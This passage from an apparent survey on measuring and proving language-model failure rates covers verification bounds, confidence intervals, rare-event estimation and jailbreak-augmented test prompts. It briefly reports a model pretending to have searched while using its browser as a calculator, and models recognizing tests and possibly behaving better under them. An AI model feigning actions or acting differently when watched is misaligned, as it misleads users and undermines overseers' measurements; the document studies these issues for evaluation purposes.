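The program stops here, after three forward passes. The unresolved tips have a total probability of 0.045 + 0.006 + 0.04 = 0.091, which is the gap between the bounds. The probability of a correct answer is between 0.855 and 0.946. This is an absolute claim about a random process. The program computed the bounds without sampling, so an unlucky sample cannot have made them misleading.

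The proof that the bounds are sound is short. A forward pass divides the probability of a tip among its continuations, so the tips always add up to 1 and neither bound moves. The lower bound rises by an answer's probability when the oracle accepts it, and the upper bound falls by that probability when the oracle rejects it. The bounds can only tighten, and a user who stops early still has a valid result. The proof assumes that the model always finishes its answer, which a length limit guarantees.

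Always exploring the most probable tip reaches a given tolerance in as few forward passes as any other method that explores the tree one pass at a time. The beginning of an answer is at least as probable as any of its continuations, so every such method has to explore all the beginnings with a probability above ε, and picking the most probable tip explores only those. At any one length there are fewer than 1/ε of them, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

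Some oracles allow a shortcut. If the oracle rejects everything that begins with "No", the program can reject the tip "No" as soon as it appears. In the example, this saves the third forward pass and lowers the upper bound to 0.94.

### What the bounds showed for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Downloadable models suited the test because anyone who has the weights can remove a filter or a grammar, leaving only the model's own distribution.

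The prompts covered three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt listed five people's names and email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and the oracle rejected any answer that contained one of 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the coding task, the model continued a C or C++ file that broke off just before an insecure line, and the oracle was a set of rules for spotting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model continued provocative text, and the oracle was Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that pushed the model toward unwanted output, so the results don't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

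The program labeled a prompt risky if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable answer was below 0.9, and safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9. It left the prompt undecided if the bounds fell on either side of 0.9, as they do in the example of 17. "Safe" is a lenient label, since up to one answer in ten can be unacceptable.

| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
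|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another. Qwen3-4B had by far the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but about as many as Gemma-3-12B for insecure code.

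Sampling can also produce sound bounds if the tester adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers drawn. Wadhwa and colleagues compared this method with their own program. On toxicity, their program found 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it found only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same classifications, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes. Sampling wastes effort because repeated answers add nothing to the total, and each draw recomputes the beginning it shares with earlier ones.

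Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity and 3.5 seconds for privacy, with 32 prompts running at once. To keep the tree small, the program followed only the most probable tokens at each step. It counted the probability of the other tokens in the upper bound, so the bound remained sound.

The method takes little computation only when answers are short. The limit was 16 tokens for an email address and 32 for the other tasks, while a chatbot's answer often runs to hundreds. As answers get longer, probability spreads over more wordings, and the probability of each one can fall below the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance helps, but only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126 and still left 99 of the 300 prompts unresolved.

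Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to prove things about, because the reasoning is far too long to explore. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and computed bounds on the answer that followed each chain. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, was risky after some chains and safe after others on seven of the ten toxicity prompts. Each bound is proved only for an answer that follows one particular chain, and a user who asks again will get a different chain.

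The main results are for a decoder that samples from the whole distribution at temperature 1. Wadhwa and colleagues also reran Qwen3-4B under settings that cut off improbable tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, with *p* at 0.8 and *k* at 20, the number of safe prompts in the coding task rose from 53 to 189 while the number of risky ones hardly changed, from 103 to 102, so most of the open prompts became safe. Greedy decoding allows only one answer to each prompt, so it left no prompt open. With it, 215 prompts were safe and 85 were risky, and the model failed on those 85 every time.

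### Proving that a rare failure can happen

Nazeri and colleagues use the same kind of tree but compute only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. Their oracle has to treat an answer as harmful once it contains something harmful, whatever follows. The bound is the total probability of the harmful answers the search has found. It is sound whichever path the search takes, because leaving answers out can only make the total smaller.

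This freedom lets them guide the search with a method that has no guarantee. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, record the model's internal activity on each, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The search then favours beginnings that are probable and that move the model's activity in that direction.

One test used a request for the ingredients of an explosive and limited the search to 1,000 tokens. On Microsoft's Phi-4, at temperature 1 and with *k* at 10, the search proved that the probability of a harmful answer is at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. None of the answers sampled with the same number of tokens was harmful, so a standard statistical interval ran from 0 to 0.264. On Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, the proved minimum was about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

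These figures refute a claim that the model never gives such an answer. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but that could not have refuted the claim, because the decoder kept only ten tokens at each step. The figures are of little use for estimating how often the failure happens, because the bound for Phi-4 is compatible with true rates of both one in ten trillion and one in five. A lower bound also cannot show that a prompt is safe.

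Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, giving both the same budget. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, their program proved 47 prompts risky, and their implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method proved 20. But a prompt counted as risky only if more than one answer in ten was unacceptable, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

### Proofs about every input in a small region

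Both methods fix the prompt. Researchers who verify other kinds of neural networks usually let the input vary and prove that the output meets a requirement for every input in some region. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network called ACAS Xu. Its inputs are five measurements, such as another aircraft's distance and speed, and its output is one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a network that classifies images, the usual requirement is that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most some small amount.

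Such a region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier computes with ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate this with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds these to get *z*. Each *y* lies between −2 and 2, so a verifier that keeps only the ranges concludes that *z* lies between −4 and 4. But *z* equals $2x_1$, so it always lies between −2 and 2. The network therefore meets a requirement that *z* stay below 3, but this verifier cannot prove it. A better verifier also carries the formulas forward and gets the exact range.

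Real networks also contain steps that no single linear formula describes, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where the number is negative and one where it isn't, or use a looser formula that covers both. Splitting always gives an answer eventually, but 50 such steps can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. The general problem is NP-complete, and a verifier that always reaches an answer can take exponential time.

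Bounds also get looser from layer to layer. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain ranges in parts of some small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The resulting bounds differed from those of the better method by about 4 to 6 units with four layers and by more than 750 with six. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they can seldom be used to prove anything.

Large language models have many more layers than these networks, and their inputs raise further problems. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, and the model first turns each token into a list of numbers. A region around those numbers consists mostly of points that match no token. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that can only be "Yes" or "No", coded as 0 and 1. A verifier that allows the whole range may report a failure at 0.97, which is not a possible input. A small region around a prompt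 may also leave out the paraphrases that people care about, since their numbers can be far from the prompt's.

Checking all the prompts up to some length avoids meaningless points, but the number of prompts grows exponentially with the length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that only sees a model's outputs has to try all of them in the worst case, because the one prompt it skips may be the one that fails. They look for a way around this by translating the model into a simpler kind of machine that existing methods can analyse. Their translation covers a transformer with a single layer. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.)

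Some results about transformers can be proved over a small region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much weight each earlier token gets. For example, its methods can certify that the same few tokens get the most weight for every input close to a given one. This helps explain how a model works, but a model can attend to the right tokens and still give a wrong answer.

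### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

The worst case that Agarwal and colleagues describe doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the weights. If people know why a model gives the right answers, they may not have to try every prompt to prove that it does, much as the invariant in the last section covered every pair of numbers at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) attempted such a proof for a very small transformer in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

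Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to try them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the lists.

The models had learned a simple procedure. Each model attends more to larger numbers, giving 41 about 3.4 times as much weight as 40, and then copies the numbers it attends to. The largest number therefore has the most influence on the output.

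The proof uses this to reduce the number of lists it must check. In the list [12, 40, 5, 7], both 12 and 5 could distract the model from 40. In place of this list, the proof checks lists with the same largest and last numbers but only one other distractor, such as [12, 40, 12, 7] and [5, 40, 5, 7]. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of distractors can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. If the model is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the mixed one. Further shortcuts replace parts of the calculation with their worst possible values.

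| Method | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also replace some parts with their worst values | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The 95.3% is a lower bound on accuracy over all the lists, proved with about four million times less computation than testing every list. It has no sampling error, although it is a claim about a share of prompts. But it doesn't show which lists the model gets wrong. It is also lower than the true accuracy because the explanation is incomplete, and the proof has to assume that anything unexplained reduces accuracy as much as possible.

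Each part of a network differs slightly from its explanation. In practice these differences mostly cancel, but unless we know why, a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Some of the proofs that needed less computation guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%, while a program that always answers 63 is right on 6% of the lists.

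Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives useful bounds for all inputs on part of a network that adds numbers as on a clock face, and computing them takes a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports useful accuracy bounds for most of the networks tested on a more general kind of arithmetic. In one case, a new explanation of the network yielded a bound of 100% while an older one yielded 0%, so a proof can show that an explanation is weak even when the network works perfectly.

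In all of this work, someone had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features across all its layers. The experiments used a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million parameters, about two thousand times fewer than Llama-3.3-70B. The method gave a useful bound for single layers but not for the whole model, because the errors were too large. So nobody has yet turned an explanation of how a language model of practical size works into a proof of its accuracy.

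### From the mathematical model to the server

The bounds for five large models are theorems about the probabilities each model assigns, but a server computes those probabilities with rounding. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a verification of Qwen3-4B with identical settings, between 3 and 6 of the 300 prompts changed class because the server returned slightly different probabilities. Their program is deterministic, and each run was sound for the probabilities it received.

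In Horace He's experiment, batch size affected the order of addition, which is one way such differences arise. Cordeiro and colleagues list others, including software that switches algorithms depending on the workload. The file format that verifiers usually read doesn't record the order of operations, so the verified network and the running one can differ. Researchers have found inputs that violate a certificate once a computer rounds the numbers, and have built networks with hidden faults that no verifier assuming exact arithmetic can detect.

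Proofs can allow for rounding, as Gross and colleagues do in a separate step. For the bounds on a single prompt, a margin would be enough. If a server's raw scores never differ from the verified ones by more than η, each token's probability after softmax differs by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, and the probability of an answer of *L* tokens differs by at most a factor of $e^{2\eta L}$. With η at 0.0005 and 32 tokens, that factor is about 1.03, so a proved lower bound of 0.93 would still guarantee 0.90 on the server. This would require showing that the scores stay within the margin, by analysing the software or by fixing the order of its operations, as He did.

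People outside the company that runs a model usually cannot carry out such a proof. BEAVER needs the probabilities of all the tokens it explores, and a closed chatbot doesn't provide them. Users then have to trust that the company verified the same weights and decoding settings that it serves.

The oracle is also fixed. In an earlier set of runs on 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which Detoxify counts a text as toxic. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both counts are proved, but the proofs cannot show which threshold matches what people mean by toxic.

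Finally, each bound covers one exact prompt. A proof about "Is 17 prime?" doesn't apply to "Is 17 a prime number?", because the different tokens give the model different numbers to work with. Two minutes per prompt is practical for a few hundred prompts but not for everything users might type. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set so that they could make a statistical claim about the whole set.

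## Error rates estimated from samples

BEAVER proved 153 of the 300 privacy prompts risky for Qwen3-4B. Wadhwa and colleagues drew those prompts at random from a larger set, so it also follows, with 95% confidence, that between 45% and 57% of the prompts in that set are risky for this model. Testers can make the same kind of statistical claim about a model whose weights they cannot see, since they need only prompts, answers and an oracle.

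### From a sample to an interval

Write π(*x*) for the probability that the prompt distribution gives to prompt *x*, and *f*(*x*) for the probability that the oracle rejects the model's answer to *x*. The failure rate over the whole distribution is

$$p = \sum_x \pi(x)\,f(x).$$

A tester draws *n* prompts independently from π, runs the model once on each and counts the rejected answers, *k*. Every trial fails with the same unknown probability *p*, so *k* has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The precision of *k*/*n* as an estimate of *p* depends on *n* and hardly at all on the number of possible prompts. A thousand random prompts give about the same precision whether there are a million possible prompts or a billion.

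The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. Their upper limit $p_U$ is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only α:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

For a one-sided limit with 95% confidence, α is 0.05. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead, and its lower limit is calculated in the same way from the probability of *k* or more failures.

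If there are no failures, only the term $(1-p_U)^n$ is left, and the limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.30%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n*, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%.

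The 95% describes the method. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times with new prompts, the limit would be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.3%. That rate is a fixed number, and assigning probabilities to its possible values requires some prior belief about them.

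A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If a company runs this test on 20 versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one completes it without a failure is about 64%. Reporting only that version's result would be misleading, even if every test was run properly.

Many evaluations use a simpler interval, the score plus or minus about two standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this method fails on small tests. If a model gets all of 100 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the same result runs from 96.4% to 100%.

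The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, an approximation from 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods by how wide their intervals were and how often they contained the true value, and also chose Wilson's for right-or-wrong scores. Wilson's interval works well on average but can do badly when failures are rare. For example, if a model fails 0.17% of the time and the test has 100 questions, a single failure puts the interval's lower limit at 0.177%, above the true rate. The interval then contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens in 84% of tests rather than the stated 95%. Clopper–Pearson intervals can be wider than necessary, but they contain the true value at least as often as stated, so they are better suited to claims about rare failures.

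### Programs that generate the prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for specifying the distribution from which prompts are drawn. A Lumos program represents the things that can occur in a prompt as points in a graph and links those that belong together. It also sets the confidence level, the number of trials and the statistical method. The rest describes a single trial: which points to pick at random, how to turn them into a prompt, and which oracle judges the answer. The software runs the trial *n* times with fresh random numbers and computes the confidence interval.

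One program tests whether a model that accepts images can identify when a car should brake in the rain. In each trial, the program randomly chooses a road barrier or an empty road, and a driving simulator renders the view from the car. The model then answers "Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here?" The program's choice of scene determines the right answer, so the oracle only has to compare the model's "yes" or "no" with it. Chaudhary and colleagues ran 200 trials for each of six such programs on two small open models.

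| Question | Weather | Llava-1.5-7B: share correct | Qwen2-VL-7B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary to stop? | Clear | 19–30% | 49–61% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Heavy rain | 58–71% | 79–90% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Clear | 89–96% | 78–88% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Heavy rain | 50–62% | 3–10% |
| Does a building block the route? | Clear | 58–73% | 76–88% |
| Does a building block the route? | Heavy rain | 48–63% | 81–91% |

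The drop for Qwen2-VL on right turns is far too large to be due to chance. Chaudhary and colleagues call it a critical safety failure, but whether it is one depends on the oracle. The road was always clear for the turn, so the oracle accepted only "yes". A cautious driving instructor might have accepted one of the rejected answers, that a turn "is not advisable" because of poor visibility. A different oracle could produce a very different estimate with an equally narrow interval.

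Chaudhary and colleagues also combined sampling with the proved bounds from BEAVER. They wrote ten programs, each of which took one prompt from the Enron email task and put a random mixture of jailbreak instructions (text meant to override a model's refusals) in front of it. For each of 50 prompts per program, BEAVER computed sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer leaks no address. The lower limit for the whole distribution is the average of the 50 lower bounds minus a margin, and the upper limit is the average of the upper bounds plus a margin. The margin allows for having seen only *n* prompts:

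$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here *V* is the variance of the 50 bounds, and δ is 0.025 for each limit, so that both hold together with 95% confidence.

Averaged over the ten programs, the lower and upper limits on the probability of leaking nothing were 39% and 90% for Llama-3.2-3B, and 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing an address. However, its upper limit varied sharply between programs. It was 100% for seven of them, which is compatible with no leaks, and 20.9% for the other three. With 50 prompts, the second term of the margin alone is 20.9 percentage points, so BEAVER's upper bounds for those three must have been practically zero, which means that the model leaked an address almost every time. The remaining uncertainty came entirely from the small number of prompts. About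 1,000 prompts would have reduced that term to one percentage point.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they drew one answer per prompt using each model's default decoding settings, the interval for answers that leaked nothing was 94% to 99% for both models. They attribute the difference to the decoder. But discarding improbable tokens could hardly reduce leaks to between 1% and 6% of answers if leaks were nearly certain in three programs out of ten.

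### Grouped questions and mistaken judges

The Clopper–Pearson limit holds for independent trials that all have the same chance of failing. Lumos therefore requires that outside tools, such as a model used as a judge, keep no memory between trials and don't change during the test. But test questions can also depend on each other, because writers often produce several from one passage or template.

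Suppose a test of 1,000 questions consists of 100 problems, each in ten wordings, and the model always gets either all ten wordings right or all ten wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent results. If there are no failures, the correct limit is 3.0%, ten times the 0.3% that the formula gives for 1,000 trials.

Results for different wordings of the same question usually agree only in part. If the results within a group of *m* questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions then has a margin of about 5.8 percentage points instead of 2.5. Standard formulas correct for this grouping, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the usual correction also gives wrong coverage on small tests.

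An oracle that makes mistakes is a more serious problem, because more data doesn't correct its errors. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge used as the oracle misclassifies 2% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge will reject about 21, of which about 20 are good. The 95% interval for 21 rejections runs from 1.3% to 3.2%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. With a million answers, the interval would be very narrow but still centred on about 2.1%.

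If testers know the judge's error rates, they can subtract the expected false alarms. But here an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate is as large as the failure rate they want to measure. To know the false-alarm rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, people would have to check the judge on about 75,000 good answers. A judge can also make the failure rate look too low. If it overlooks half of all failures and never raises a false alarm, the true limit is twice the reported one. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the judge's accuracy, and treat better judges as a separate problem.

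### When the prompts in use are different

An interval applies to the distribution that the tester sampled. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this into its definition of reliability, which refers to an "operational profile" (the distribution of tasks in use) and a stated definition of failure, and isn't a property of the model alone. If the prompts in use come from another distribution, π′, researchers speak of *distribution shift*. How much harm it can do depends on how the two distributions differ. If no prompt is more than *c* times as probable in use as in the test, then

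$$\sum_x \pi'(x)\,f(x)\;\le\; c\sum_x \pi(x)\,f(x),$$

so a limit of 0.3% becomes at most 3% when *c* is 10. If users send prompts that the test could never have drawn, no such *c* exists and the test gives no guarantee about them.

The bound matters more because failures are often spread unevenly over prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with about 100,000 versions each. In one template, the model must calculate how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about 82% of the errors on this template occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Suppose that this fraction appears in 5% of the test problems. A user would then see about 16 times the test's error rate if all their problems contained the fraction, and about a fifth of it if none did.

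Developers can reduce the shift by sampling real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team compared its predictions with what the new model did in real use, analysing about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. This comparison is a much harder test of an error rate than a confidence interval, because it also checks whether the sampled prompts resemble those in real use.

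Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, the predicted rate would give three or four cases, and a Clopper–Pearson interval would put the rate at no more than about 5 per 100,000, far below the real rate.

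Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, including tools that behaved differently, rather than to the prompts. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The live system also changes. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single release than between releases, partly because OpenAI updated the standing instructions that precede each conversation. An interval estimated in March may therefore no longer apply in May.

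Ordinary test prompts also have the disadvantage that models can recognize them. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and had it judge whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of the real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate applies only to tests.

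### Failures too rare to count

Some systems need failure rates too low to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about once in ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, about 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

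Engineers had hoped to do better by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that engineers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate, the probability that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another *t* hours is

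$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%. Anyone who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must be almost that confident in the program's reliability before the test begins.

Language models are easier to test than flight controllers in one respect. They answer separate requests instead of running continuously, so a tester can run as many requests in parallel as the budget allows. A large company could test three million short answers, but for a limit of one in a billion it would need three billion answers without a failure and an oracle that hardly ever raises a false alarm. Rates that low matter because popular models receive billions of requests a day, and a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures per billion requests.

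*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests needed by testing more often where failures are common and correcting for the bias. If a tester draws prompts from another distribution *Q*, each failure counts as π(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a failure. For example, if the fraction 2/7 appears in 5% of the juggling problems but the tester puts it in half of the trials, each failure on such a problem counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *Q* can draw every prompt on which the model might fail.

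Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes ten million answers with plain sampling. They learned a suitable *Q* from early failures and needed up to 156 times fewer answers for the same precision. Counting a failure when the majority of several answers was wrong, they estimated that Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time on one template and gpt-oss-20b 0.025%. The method works because someone wrote the templates and knows the probability of every problem, but nobody knows the probability of every message that people might send to a chatbot.

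Other researchers fix the prompt and look for rare answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them by how likely the original model is to produce them. It can estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would contain no failure about 95% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but devote more of the sampling to answer beginnings that seem likely to lead to a failure.

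### Extrapolating to larger deployments

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* of a harmful answer, which can be informative even when every sampled answer was harmless. They then model how the highest *p* rises with the number of prompts *n*, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under this statistical model, −log *p* for the worst of *n* prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

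Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third with a tenfold increase in prompts. If that trend continues, the developer can forecast a serious failure without having seen one: the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

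In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can miss real failures, which makes them the more dangerous error. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they are weaker than a Clopper–Pearson limit because they have no stated chance of error and depend on the trend continuing. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, and assumed that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

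In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct their own distribution of prompts. They use a second model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of tokens, so every region of prompts has a well-defined probability. They then estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if one prompt in ten makes the model write more than some length, one in ten of those makes it write much more, and one in ten of those makes it exceed the limit, the probability of exceeding the limit is one in a thousand. This worked with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Eshra and colleagues caution that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and a different second model gives different numbers.

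### Prompts that someone chooses

All these methods assume that prompts are drawn at random, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon tries different wordings until one works, then reuses it and shares it with others. A prompt with a probability of one in a billion in the test may make up all of an attacker's requests. In that case, *c* in the earlier inequality is a billion and the bound is useless. An attacker who doesn't find a better prompt can still repeat the same one until a rare harmful answer appears.

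Testers can include attacks in the distribution, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with their random mixtures of jailbreak instructions. The interval then holds for attackers who mix those instructions in the same way, but real attackers read the published list, see what fails and write something new. Jones and colleagues also excluded attackers who adapt from their study. Ordinary users change their behaviour too, for instance by giving a more capable model harder work, but they usually do so gradually, so developers can take a new sample. An error rate measured on recent traffic is therefore good evidence about accidental failures among ordinary users. When someone is searching for a failure, the risk depends on whether a bad prompt exists and how hard it is to find.

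### Average performance and exact correctness

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that average performance is the wrong aim for deduction, even without an attacker. Ordinary training and testing aim for a low average failure rate, $\sum_x \pi(x) f(x)$. *Exact learning*, an idea from the 1980s, aims for a low worst-case failure rate, $\max_x f(x)$, which is zero only if the model is right on every input.

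A model's highest error rate on any single prompt equals its highest average error rate over any distribution of prompts, because a distribution can put all its weight on one prompt. György and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose system doesn't know how people will use it, and so has to consider every distribution. For a task with clear rules, such as arithmetic or applying a tax code, the system would then have to be right on every well-formed input.

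György and colleagues also argue that a model can score well on average without having learned the rule at all. They call this a statistical shortcut. A crude example is the program that answers "No" to every question about primes. In one experiment they cite, models that were perfect on new examples from the training distribution did no better than guessing on another distribution, although their networks could have represented the correct rule. They prove that this can happen even with very simple rules, unless the training method suits the task or the number of examples is enormous.

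The case for exactness is strongest for long deductions. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a deduction of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. The paper's evidence that current models fall short is weaker, because its examples, such as GPT-4 solving 0.6% of a set of travel-planning problems, come from models that are now old. Even according to the paper, newer models often fix the reported failures.

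The worst case is also a poor measure for comparing models. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, so a single failing prompt gives it the worst possible score. A model that fails on one input in a billion then ranks no higher than one that fails on half of them. Someone choosing between two imperfect models needs the average of *f*(*x*), preferably over prompts like their own.

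Sampling also cannot show that a model has achieved exact learning. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is above zero however large *n* is. Establishing correctness on every input requires a proof or, if the set of inputs is small enough, a test of every case. But reliable deduction doesn't always require an exact model. AI systems helped complete the machine-checked proofs of cryptographic code described earlier, where a model's incorrect attempt does no harm if the proof checker rejects it.

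## Statistical guarantees for a single answer

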